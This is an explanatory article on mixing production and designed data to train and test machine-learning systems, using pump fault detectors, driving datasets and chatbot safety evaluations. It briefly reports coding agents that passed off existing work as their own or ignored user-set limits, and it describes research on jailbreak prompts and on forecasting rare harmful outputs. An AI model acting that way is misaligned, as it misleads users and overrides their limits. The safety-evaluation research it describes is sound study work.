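# Combining designed and production data to train and test machine-learning systems

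## What production data and designed data can each show

To build software that recognises a worn bearing, a pedestrian or an abusive message, engineers generally train a machine-learning model on examples instead of writing out rules. They give a training program a large collection of examples, called the training set, usually with the correct answers attached, and the program adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples. They keep a second collection, the test set, out of training and use it afterwards to estimate how well the model handles new inputs.

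Training and test examples come from two main sources. Production data are records of a system's normal operation, such as readings from a working machine or conversations between a chatbot and its users. Designed data are examples that people stage, simulate, write or generate to cover conditions they have chosen. Production data show how often things happen but contain few or no examples of rare failures. Designed data supply those examples, but the designers set the proportions, and a staged failure may not look like a real one.

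### Examples from a machine, a vehicle and a chatbot

Production data tends to contain many examples of normal operation and few of failure. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Gama and colleagues, 2022) presents almost 11 million data points from the air compressor on the roof of a metro train in Porto, Portugal. Sensors recorded pressures, oil temperature, motor current and valve signals once a second between January and June 2022. The operator's maintenance reports for those months list three failures, of which two were air leaks and one was an oil leak. The dataset therefore has ample material for studying how the compressor behaves on an ordinary working day, but only one example of an oil leak.

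Bruinsma, Geertsma and colleagues (2023), in *Motor current and vibration monitoring dataset for various faults*, deliberately created faults in centrifugal pumps on a test installation. They used bearings with one, two or three lines, each 1 mm wide and 0.35 mm deep, milled into the raceway (the track on which the balls run), with more lines for greater severity. They also had a rotor bent in a press, and closed valves step by step to mimic cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form inside a pump. They introduced one fault at a time and returned the machine to a healthy state before the next, so the labels are close to perfect, though the realism is weaker. The pump ran a little roughly even with unrestricted flow, so the "healthy" recordings are not entirely free of cavitation, and assembling the damaged pump bearings accidentally marked the inner ring as well, at every severity. The number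 of recordings of each fault follows the test schedule, so it doesn't show how often shafts bend in service.

Selected production data lies between the two. It consists of real records that someone has picked because they are hard, rare or failed. In *CARE to Compare*, Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) arranged 89 years of records from 36 wind turbines into 95 datasets, of which 44 lead up to a fault and 51 show normal behaviour. The readings are real, but the compilers chose the near-even split so that others could compare fault detectors, and it doesn't show how often turbines fail. A single filtering step can also distort the failure rate. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) describes an experiment on the Porto compressor that used only the records from the day before each failure to the day after, to make evaluation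 quick. Failures are far more common in the resulting 606,424 samples than they were on the train.

Driving supplies all three kinds on a larger scale. Waymo (2026), a driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars had covered nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026. Most driving is uneventful. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of the company's logs for difficult situations such as construction zones, animals on the road and other vehicles cutting in. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. The published dataset consists of 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, all of them selected production data.

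For scenes missing from its logs, Waymo generates artificial camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data with a simulator that can produce a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Designed data can also cover ordinary situations. Some years earlier, Waymo (2020) described more than 40,000 structured test scenarios, which included events its staff had never seen on a public road as well as nuisances like following a large garbage truck down a narrow street while it stops every hundred feet or so. A single example can also combine production and designed data. One of the newer simulations begins with a recording of a real event, which is production data, and then switches to generated images of a car coming the wrong way, which are designed data.

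A single report on a chatbot can include all three kinds of data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a language model, describes designed data in the form of long test conversations on mental health, in which simulated users put the model under pressure. It also describes selected data, called "Production Benchmarks", built from difficult conversations of the kind that occur in production, around cases in which earlier models had not responded well. For a third evaluation, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, with identifying details removed, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. These conversations are close to a representative sample, meaning production records drawn at random so that each kind appears about as often as it does in use. The match is imperfect because the users' messages came from production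 with an older model, and people may write differently to a new one.

Names for these kinds of data vary between fields. Engineers also call production data operational data, field data or live traffic. In *“Designed Data” and “Organic Data”*, Groves (2011), then director of the US Census Bureau, contrasted surveys, which people design with a use in mind, with the "organic" data that search engines, traffic cameras and shop scanners produce as a by-product. Groves compared organic data to a typewriter with an unknown set of keys disabled, and wanted designed data to fill the gaps. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for showing that machine-learning systems are safe, makes nearly the same distinction, between data from a controlled process and data from observing an uncontrolled one.

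### Frequencies and scores

In an invented example, a pump-fault detector receives 1 million sensor records a month. Fault A occurs in 1 of every 10,000 records, and fault B in 1 of every 2 million. Each fault is a failure mode, a distinct way something goes wrong.

The distribution of the records describes which kinds occur and how often. A base rate is one part of that distribution, the share of production records that belong to a given class or failure mode, here 1 in 10,000 for fault A. A base rate needs a stated unit, such as records or events. The Porto compressor's three failures lasted about 71 hours in all, which at one reading a second could produce some 250,000 failure records. Failure records were therefore not especially rare on that train, but they came from only three events, and thousands of consecutive readings from one oil leak are a poor substitute for data from a second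 leak.

Engineers often divide the possible inputs into strata (singular stratum), which are groups defined so that every input falls into exactly one. The pump records might be divided by motor speed, or by speed and fault together. In the driving dataset of Xu and colleagues, a tag similarly assigns each segment to one of 11 types of scenario. Strata let an engineer take many examples from a small group and few from a large one while still knowing which group each example came from.

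Three scores describe how a detector performs:

- The detection rate is the share of real failures that the detector flags. Other authors call it recall or sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal records that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are real failures.

Recall is calculated only from the failures and the false-alarm rate only from the normal records, so adding more normal records to a test set need not change either. Precision depends on both classes. If failures become rarer and the detector stays the same, precision falls because there are fewer failures to detect but no fewer false alarms. Precision measured on a test set in which half the records are faulty is therefore no guide to the precision a maintenance crew will see in practice.

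Even the detection rate depends on the test set, because it is an average over the failures the set contains. A bearing with three milled lines is presumably easier to catch than a bearing with one, so the same detector can have different detection rates on two test sets with the same number of bearing faults if one set contains more of the severe cases.

### Rare events and rare errors

Rare events and rare errors call for different data. A rare event is something in the world that a detector must catch, such as fault B or a car on the wrong side of the road. A rare error is a mistake by the learned system, which may happen on an ordinary input.

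The coding tests in the GPT-5.5 card are an example of the second. OpenAI replayed recent sessions in which its models had worked on internal programming tasks, had GPT-5.5 produce the next step, and used an automatic monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases, and level 4 never occurred. The tasks were the daily work of the company's programmers, but the model's conduct was rare, such as treating existing work as its own or ignoring a limit the user had set.

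An event in the world and a model failure can coincide, as when the pump detector misses fault B, but the event exists whether or not anyone has built a model. Engineers can describe a fault like B in advance, estimate its base rate from maintenance records and produce it with a milling machine. Ashmore and colleagues give two other examples, a fly on a camera lens and a cracked lens. The fly belongs to the environment and the crack to the equipment, but both are events outside the model. A model may still read either image correctly, and engineers can find out whether it does only by running it.

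An error is therefore specific to a particular version of a model. Retraining the detector does not change the base rate of fault B, but it may change every one of the detector's mistakes. This matters when engineers assemble hard cases from past errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Attacking models had generated these prompts against earlier GPT models. Two of the earlier models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often than Astra. The card describes this as expected because of how the prompts were generated, and adds that the older models' scores do not represent their performance on real traffic. Some of the newer model's lead on such a set may well be real, but some of it is likely to come from how the prompts were selected.

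### Coverage against frequency

A random sample of production records preserves how often each case occurs but misses rare cases, which a designed set covers without preserving their frequencies. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for machine-learning data, calls for every operational situation to be sufficiently represented and, for evaluating operational performance, for conditions to appear in the proportions expected during operation. Both requirements are reasonable, but they conflict for the pump detector. A random sample of any convenient size will probably contain no fault B, and a set with equal numbers of normal, A and B records does not show that B is the rarer fault.

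OpenAI's figures for harassment show how far results from designed and production data can diverge. On the Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations chosen for their difficulty, 82.2% of GPT-5.5's responses were acceptable, so nearly 18% were not. On a sample that resembled production, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would count as potential violations. These are not quite the same measurement, and OpenAI describes the second method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. The benchmark score shows where the model still fails and whether a new version does better (GPT-5.1 had scored 70.6%), while the second figure is meant to estimate how often potential violations occur in production.

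Designed and production data also differ in control and realism. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, compared simulation, test tracks and real-world trials. In simulation, testers control the environment, can repeat results and can study accidents without anyone getting hurt, but the input may be unrealistic. Real-world trials are hard to repeat and testers cannot control the surroundings, but the input is real and "may contain unanticipated events". A designed set can cover only the conditions that somebody thought of, so production is still where unanticipated failure modes show up.

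Sources disagree somewhat about what the conflict means for training. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes that training data are for improving the model, while test data should accurately reflect operating conditions. On that view, a training set may differ from production data as much as is useful. Ashmore and colleagues largely agree, and their list of accepted methods includes adding extra copies of examples from a scarce class and even inputs that would hardly ever occur in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) is stricter. It objects that lists of conditions drawn up for completeness do not capture the required statistics, and holds that training data too must be "statistically balanced". Its model of a representative sample is the German microcensus, a large official household survey.

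The disagreement is partly about what "balance" means. For Ashmore and colleagues, it chiefly concerns how many examples each class has within the dataset, whereas the microcensus comparison suggests proportions that match the population. A pump dataset with as many faulty records as normal ones is balanced in the first sense and badly unbalanced in the second. There is also a disagreement of substance, and here the case of fault B seems to favour the looser view. A census-like sample works when every group is large enough to appear in it, but a training set with production frequencies would contain few or no examples of fault B to learn from.

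Training and testing therefore need different mixes of data. The training set for the pump detector must contain far more examples of fault B than production data does. A test set used to estimate performance in use (operational testing) must keep the production proportions, or its results must be corrected to match them. A test set used to expose weaknesses (debug testing) can contain as many difficult cases as its designers like, provided that nobody quotes its error rate as the rate in use.

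## Calculating whether production will supply enough failures

A team that knows roughly how rare a fault is can estimate how many examples production will supply. If the fault occurs in a share p of records, n records contain np cases on average. The chance that they contain none is (1 − p)^n, because each record has a 1 − p chance of being free of the fault.

In the pump example, with 1 million records a month, six months of production yield on average about 600 cases of fault A (1 in 10,000 records) and 3 of fault B (1 in 2 million). There is a 5% chance of no fault B cases in that time, and a 42% chance of two or fewer.

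This arithmetic assumes independent records, but readings taken a second apart are not independent. If each occurrence of fault B lasted for 100 consecutive records, the expected number of occurrences in six months at the same base rate would be 0.03 instead of 3, and the chance of seeing none would be 97%. Counting separate events is safer, as the Porto compressor's three long failures showed. In the rest of the pump example, every case of fault A or B is a separate event.

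### When no failure has occurred yet

Often nobody knows p, because the failure has not happened. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without cutting a bile duct cannot conclude that the risk is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three for this situation. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, which is 3% for the surgeon.

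The rule comes from the probability of seeing no failures in n cases, which is (1 − p)^n when the failure rate is p. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to 3/n for all but small samples. With 30 cases, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

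Six months of pump records with no fault B would put the upper limit at 3 in 6 million, or 1 in 2 million, which is fault B's actual rate. The limit also depends on how well people looked for faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers observed, and for how long. If the maintenance crew recognises only half of all B faults, the upper limit doubles to 1 in 1 million.

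The limit for a subset of the data is looser because n is smaller. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, describes applying the rule to age and gender subgroups, and it can be applied to strata in the same way. If 2% of the pump records come from high-speed running, six months without a failure at high speed gives 120,000 records and a limit of only 1 in 40,000.

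Using an upper limit as an estimate can overstate how often a failure occurs. The drug-safety guide warns that the rule can make an adverse effect nobody has observed look more frequent than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly that 95% upper bounds chosen out of caution may be counterproductive in later predictions and decisions. If a third pump fault actually occurs once in 100 million records, a team that entered the six-month limit into its budget would treat the fault as fifty times as common as it is. The article instead proposes starting from existing knowledge, such as failure records for similar pumps, and using the whole range of plausible rates throughout the calculation.

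### How many failures a test needs

The same formula, applied to missed failures instead of failures, shows how many failures a test needs. Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that its detector catches at least 95% of failures. A detector that catches exactly 95% would catch all of n independent failures with probability 0.95^n. That probability is 5.1% for 58 failures and 4.8% for 59, so catching 59 failures without a miss is enough.

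The number 59 is familiar in nuclear engineering, where it is the minimum number of simulation runs analysts need to set a limit that covers 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017, *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*). Aerospace companies use a looser standard for inspectors who look for cracks. An inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 has shown a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, according to *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an article from the standards organisation ASTM.

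| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Average number of cases in six months | 600 | 3 |
| Chance of no cases in six months | practically zero | 5% |
| Average wait for 59 cases (no misses allowed) | 18 days | 118 months |
| Average wait for 93 cases (one miss allowed) | 28 days | 186 months |

Production supplies enough cases of fault A within three weeks, but supplying enough of fault B takes almost ten years on average. To be 95% sure of collecting 59 cases of fault B, a team would have to plan for about 12 years. It would presumably replace the detector several times in that period.

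In practice 59 cases may not be enough, because even good detectors sometimes miss a failure. A detector that catches 97% of failures has only a 17% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss, and one that catches 99% has a 55% chance. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 93 cases. The team should choose the number of cases before the test starts, because adding cases after a miss raises the chance that an inadequate detector passes. For example, ASTM describes giving an inspector who misses one of 29 cracks another 17 to find. If the inspector must find all 17, one whose true detection rate is exactly 90% has about a 7% chance of passing overall, compared with 5% on the first 29 alone.

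The 59 cases also support a claim only about failures like those in the test, so a team that wants to make the claim separately for slight, moderate and severe bearing damage needs 59 cases of each. Fewer specimens can be enough for some inspections that compare a signal with a decision threshold. NASA has published guidance for showing the detection ability of such inspections with fewer than the usual 29 flawed parts.

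### Why rarity also slows learning

A few cases of fault B are also hard to learn from. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain this through the way a neural network learns. The training program repeatedly estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to improve its performance. It takes a batch of n examples, calculates the change X that each one calls for, and averages the results:

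μ₁ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

The average has the right direction over many batches, but it varies from one batch to the next. Its variance is the variance of X divided by n.

Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal events and rare, critical events, with ρ as the share of critical ones. They assume that the changes that normal events would produce cancel out, so only critical events help determine the right direction. A second estimate, μ₂, uses the same n examples but counts every normal event as zero. According to their theorem, the two estimates have the same average, and μ₂ never has the larger variance. With one more assumption, the variance of μ₁ is at least 1/ρ times that of μ₂. If one event in a million is critical, μ₁ has a million times the variance of μ₂ and would need about a million times as many examples to be equally precise. In the pump data, only about one in 2,000 batches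 of 1,000 records would include a fault B, and all the others would add noise.

The additional assumption is that X², the squared change, does not depend on whether an event is critical. Liu and Feng consider this reasonable early in training, when the network's random starting values largely determine X. It seems less reasonable later, when the network handles normal events well and needs only small changes for them. If the average X² for normal events fell to one ten-thousandth of that for critical events, the factor of a million would shrink to about 100. The changes from normal events also don't necessarily cancel out at the start, since a new pump detector has plenty to learn from healthy records. The factor of 1/ρ is therefore better read as an extreme case than as a forecast of training time, although a factor of 100 would still be a serious burden.

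The obvious remedy is to train only on critical events, but this requires deciding which events are critical. Liu and Feng point out that they must include near misses as well as crashes, because a car learns to avoid crashes by comparing actions that led to one with actions that prevented one. Much of the recording of a crash may also be uninformative, for example when nothing dangerous happened until another driver swerved. For the pump, this suggests keeping records of bearings that technicians replaced just in time, as well as those that failed.

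### Finding and labelling the cases that occur

Production data may contain failures that nobody has located. Liu and Feng put the fatality rate of human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's nearly 200 million autonomous miles would include about two fatal crashes. Unlike fatal crashes, near misses and slight bearing damage are easy to overlook.

If a reviewer needs 10 seconds to check a pump record, finding one case of fault B by random sampling takes about 5,600 hours on average, or roughly three years of full-time work. Finding one case of fault A takes about 28 hours, and finding 59 takes more than 1,600 hours. An automatic filter can sharply reduce the review time. If it selected 0.1% of six months' records and caught 80% of the B faults, reviewers would check 6,000 records in about 17 hours and find two or three real cases. However, they would never see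 the faults the filter missed, which may well be the hardest ones.

Labelling errors matter more when there are few real cases. If a reviewer wrongly marked just 1 healthy record in 100,000 as fault B, six months of data would contain 60 false cases and 3 true ones. Checking every apparent case a second time takes little extra work, and without that check most of the "failures" in the training set would be healthy pumps.

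### Forecasting rare language-model failures

For some systems, developers can learn about failures from inputs that did not cause one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may give harmful answers too rarely to show up in a test of a thousand queries but often enough to matter in billions. The researchers replaced the yes-or-no result of each query with its elicitation probability, the chance that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour if it answers that query once. A query that the model refuses in an ordinary test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, so it is a kind of near miss.

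The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. They fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extended the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect this relationship to be roughly linear for the highest scores.

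As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 0.06%. The logarithm of the second probability is about 54% of the logarithm of the first. If the logarithm shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 12%. A model that looks safe in a test of 1,000 queries would therefore be fairly easy to break with 100,000.

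To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the results for larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The remaining 28% must therefore have been wrong by more than three orders on average. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

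An error of a factor of ten may be acceptable when deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but it is a weak basis for promising a particular failure rate. The method can also require a lot of computation. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly. To measure harmful answers in any wording, they had to sample 100 or 500 outputs per query, which means at least a million outputs for 10,000 queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results do not show what happens when users change their behaviour after release.

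### Training models to fail more predictably

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found the forecasts less reliable on prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability.

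They traced the errors to several causes. A line fitted to ten scores is noisy, and this noise usually makes the forecast too high. The true relationship may also be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment, the forecast tends to be too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model), they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, used the test to forecast the deployment result, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. This error can also fall because the model behaves badly more reliably. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.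 Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower an input's risk.

One experiment used a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. The main method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly 8. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecasts each cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6. In a simple navigation task with traps, the main method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher rewards.

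Results on the real toxic prompts were more modest. In the first runs, both the main method and ordinary safety training ruined the model's replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible left it answering normally, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The fine-tuned models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Schwarzer and Niekum leave tests on the largest models to future work.

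Neither approach can account for a kind of input that is absent from the sample. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 million is of an unusual kind that reliably makes a model fail. By the formula (1 − p)^n, a test of 1 million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. If the test contains none, the line describes only the common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis indicates that using more than ten scores, or fitting a different curve, would not help, because the test contains no information about the unusual prompts.

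Their fine-tuning did reduce this error in the password game, but only because the training sets included the rare kind of prompt. Someone had already designed these prompts, using an algorithm to optimise their endings to break the model. They made up 0.32% of each set, so a mock test of 44 prompts usually had none and a mock deployment of 891 usually had at least one.

### Choosing whether to wait, search or design

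The team first decides how many separate cases it needs and by when. For testing, 59 cases is a reasonable minimum for each type of failure for which the team wants to claim a 95% detection rate. Training has no equally simple formula, so the team may have to add examples and see whether the detector improves. The team can then multiply the base rate by the number of records it expects before the deadline to calculate how many cases production will supply on average.

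Waiting for production failures makes sense if the expected number is well above the number needed and the cases arrive with reliable labels. If 59 cases are needed, an expected count of about 72 gives a 95% chance of getting enough. Fault A easily meets both conditions if the maintenance reports identify it.

If production contains enough cases but nobody has labelled them, the team should search for them. Without maintenance reports, spending 1,600 hours checking random records for fault A would be hard to justify when a filter could eliminate most of that checking. The team should still keep a random sample of production records to estimate how often the fault occurs.

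If production will not supply enough cases by the deadline, the team has to design them. Fault B will produce far too few on any ordinary schedule, though its few real cases remain valuable for checking the designed ones. For a language model, a forecast from elicitation probabilities may show which known kinds of query need more examples, but the team has to find kinds missing from the sample another way.

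When a failure has never occurred, the rule of three can show that production will supply too few cases, without an estimate of the failure's base rate. If no cases occur in a given period, the rule gives an upper limit of three cases per period of that length. Even at that limit, collecting 59 cases would take about 20 periods. If the team has seen no cases in six months, collecting 59 would take almost ten years, so it can start designing examples at once.

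## Specifying which failures and conditions the data must cover

Before designing examples, a team has to write down which ones it needs. For each failure mode, the data specification should list the conditions in which the failure can occur, the performance the detector must reach in each condition, and the minimum number of examples. A workshop asked only for "sixty bearing faults" could reasonably damage sixty bearings in the same way and run them all at the same speed.

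### From a hazard to a data requirement

The list of failures normally comes from a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how the whole system could cause harm and which of the learned component's errors would contribute. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use that analysis to specify the data.

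One example is a driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The engineers begin with a requirement that does not depend on the technology: from 50 metres away, the component must identify people on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. They then set measurable targets, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating them to within 5 pixels. They also state the conditions in which the component must meet these targets, such as the full range of lighting and any body pose. They write the data requirements only after that. These might call for images in sunlight, under cloud, in headlights on country roads and under street lamps, with each pedestrian's position marked at the point nearest the roadway.

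The same steps work for the pump. Suppose fault B is a crack in the bearing cage, the part that keeps the balls apart, and that it can make the pump seize.

| Step | Entry for fault B |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump seizes and the plant loses cooling |
| Failure mode | Cracked bearing cage |
| Conditions | Low, medium and high motor speed |
| Required performance | At least 95% of cases detected at each speed, and at most 10 false alarms a month |
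| Minimum number | 59 test cases at each speed, or 177 in all |

Production would take about 30 years to supply 177 cases. The limit on false alarms is needed because a detector could otherwise reach 95% by flagging almost everything. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and point out that errors differ in severity. A car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than one that misreads it as 70 mph, so a specification may need a stricter target for the second error.

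### Test data as requirements, training data as design

In conventional engineering, a requirements specification states what a product must do, and a design specification states how it will do it. Learned models usually have neither, because nobody writes the rules they follow. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, by engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, proposes using data for both. The test data become the requirements specification, which the developer and the customer agree on at the start. The training data become a large, indirect part of the design specification, and the developer chooses whatever data will help the model pass the test.

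Developers commonly gather all the data they can and then split it into training and test sets, without first specifying what the data must cover. The two sets resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles production data.

The proposal includes a small example for a car that must tell pedestrians from vehicles. Each cell below gives a share of the test data, followed by the percentages of pedestrians and vehicles that the model must classify correctly.

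| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine weather | 40% of the data; pedestrians 90%, vehicles 80% | 30% of the data; pedestrians 85%, vehicles 85% |
| Rain | 20% of the data; pedestrians 90%, vehicles 80% | 10% of the data; pedestrians 85%, vehicles 85% |

The numbers are illustrative. They are based on giving priority to pedestrians on a fine day, when there are many of them, and to vehicles on a rainy night.

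Separate targets prevent good results in one cell from hiding bad ones in another. In these proportions, a test set of 1,000 pedestrians has 600 by day and 400 at night. A model that exactly meets every target classifies 540 + 340 = 880 of them correctly. A model that gets 570 right by day and 310 at night also totals 880, but its night-time rate is 77.5%, below the 85% target.

Each cell also needs enough examples to support its target. Showing an 85% detection rate on rainy nights with 95% confidence requires testing at least 19 pedestrians without an error, by the same formula that gave 59 cases for a 95% rate. Rainy nights make up a tenth of the data, so a test set that keeps the table's proportions needs at least 190 pedestrians. The team can also collect extra rainy nights and correct the proportions afterwards.

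The specification can set only a share of the data for each common condition, but for failures as rare as fault B it must also state a minimum number of cases.

The proposal for training data is to find the model's weak points and then collect or generate more examples of them. In a typical case from Hawkins and colleagues, a model fails more often on images with bright sunlight, so the team gathers more of those images. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* found no standard or widely accepted process for designing training data, so this part of the specification will probably change several times during development.

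### What "complete" can mean

The AMLAS guidance calls for data requirements of four kinds:

- Relevance is how closely the data match the intended use. For example, the camera should sit where it will sit on the real vehicle, which rules out aerial views of the road.
- Completeness is how far the data cover the ways in which inputs can vary.
- Accuracy is mainly a matter of correct labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.
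- Balance is the distribution of examples over classes and over other features that matter. In one dataset for predicting kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men, a problem that equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have solved.

Completeness is the hardest of these to define because a camera or vibration sensor can produce a practically unlimited number of inputs. Data can be complete only with respect to a list of conditions, each divided into a limited number of levels. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recognises 43 types of road sign. They divide the time of day into seven periods, the weather into seven types, and the proportion of the sign that is hidden into eight levels from 0 to 70%. That gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Checking the data against these combinations might show, for example, that it has no image of a half-hidden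 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have such gaps, but they ask the team to find them systematically and explain why each one is tolerable. The team must also justify its choice of levels. On a pump, the boundaries between speed ranges should probably be set where the vibration behaves differently, such as at a resonance, rather than at round numbers.

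Some variation is too detailed to list. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that engineers can list weather and road types but not every colour, texture and pattern of pixels. They recommend using the list to decide where and when to record, and letting real surroundings supply the unspecified detail at random, which a test track or a simulator does less well. A team with a single test pump has the same problem, since every staged fault will share that pump's quirks. Using several pumps would help.

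### Covering combinations of conditions

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions such as motor speed, load and liquid temperature, each with four values, give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If technicians staged one every ten minutes, they would need about 20 years of continuous work to record each combination once for a single failure mode.

A common remedy in software testing is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. With three conditions of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four recordings are enough to cover all the pairs:

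| Recording | Speed | Load | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Light | Cold |
| 2 | Low | Heavy | Hot |
| 3 | High | Light | Hot |
| 4 | High | Heavy | Cold |

All four pairs of values appear in any two columns. The saving is far greater with more conditions. Ten conditions with four possible values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each of those has 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720. One recording covers 45 of the 720, so at least 16 recordings are needed, and 28 well-chosen ones are enough. A set of 59 test cases could therefore cover every pair of values at least twice, though the resulting detection rate would apply only to that designed mix.

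Covering all pairs of values works well when one or two conditions are enough to make the detector miss a fault, but less well when it takes three or more. Of the 7,680 possible combinations of three values, 28 recordings can include at most 3,360. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car using high beam in fog, on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. A set that covers all pairs might include fog with ice, and ice with an oncoming car, without ever including all these conditions together.

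The team can cover larger groups of conditions where its engineers expect them to interact. For example, covering all combinations of speed, load and temperature takes only 64 recordings. Hawkins and colleagues would also put difficult combinations into a separate verification set that the developers do not see.

### Limits, corners and outliers

Listing values does not settle how much attention to give the extremes. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts data by its position relative to the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system or component must work. The paper's example is a model used during take-off, whose domain runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from sea level to 15,000 feet.

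| Category | Position | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits at once | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
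| Outlier | Outside the limits | Mach 0.45 at sea level |

The model must respond correctly to edge cases and feasible corner cases, so the specification should list both. Production may contain few of them, but they are often easy to design, since a test installation can hold a pump at its maximum speed and temperature for an afternoon. Infeasible corner cases do not belong in the training data, and a plan for covering pairs should leave them out too. (Elsewhere, "edge case" often means any rare or difficult input.)

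Two further categories are harder to spot because the data appear to lie inside the limits. Kaakai and colleagues call a point an inlier if an error put it inside the limits, as when someone records an altitude of 20,000 feet as 2,000. Novelty data occur when the specification is missing a parameter. If it lists only speed and altitude, a take-off in unusually warm air may look normal even though the model responds to it incorrectly.

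The take-off example also includes an alternative to collecting more data, which is to narrow the conditions the model handles. The aircraft must be able to take off from runways as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but Kaakai and colleagues suppose that too few such take-offs have been recorded to train on. They limit the model to runways at or above sea level, and other parts of the system handle lower ones. Similarly, if a pump team could not obtain examples of faults at high speed, it could use a simple vibration alarm at those speeds.

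### What practitioners, law and standards provide

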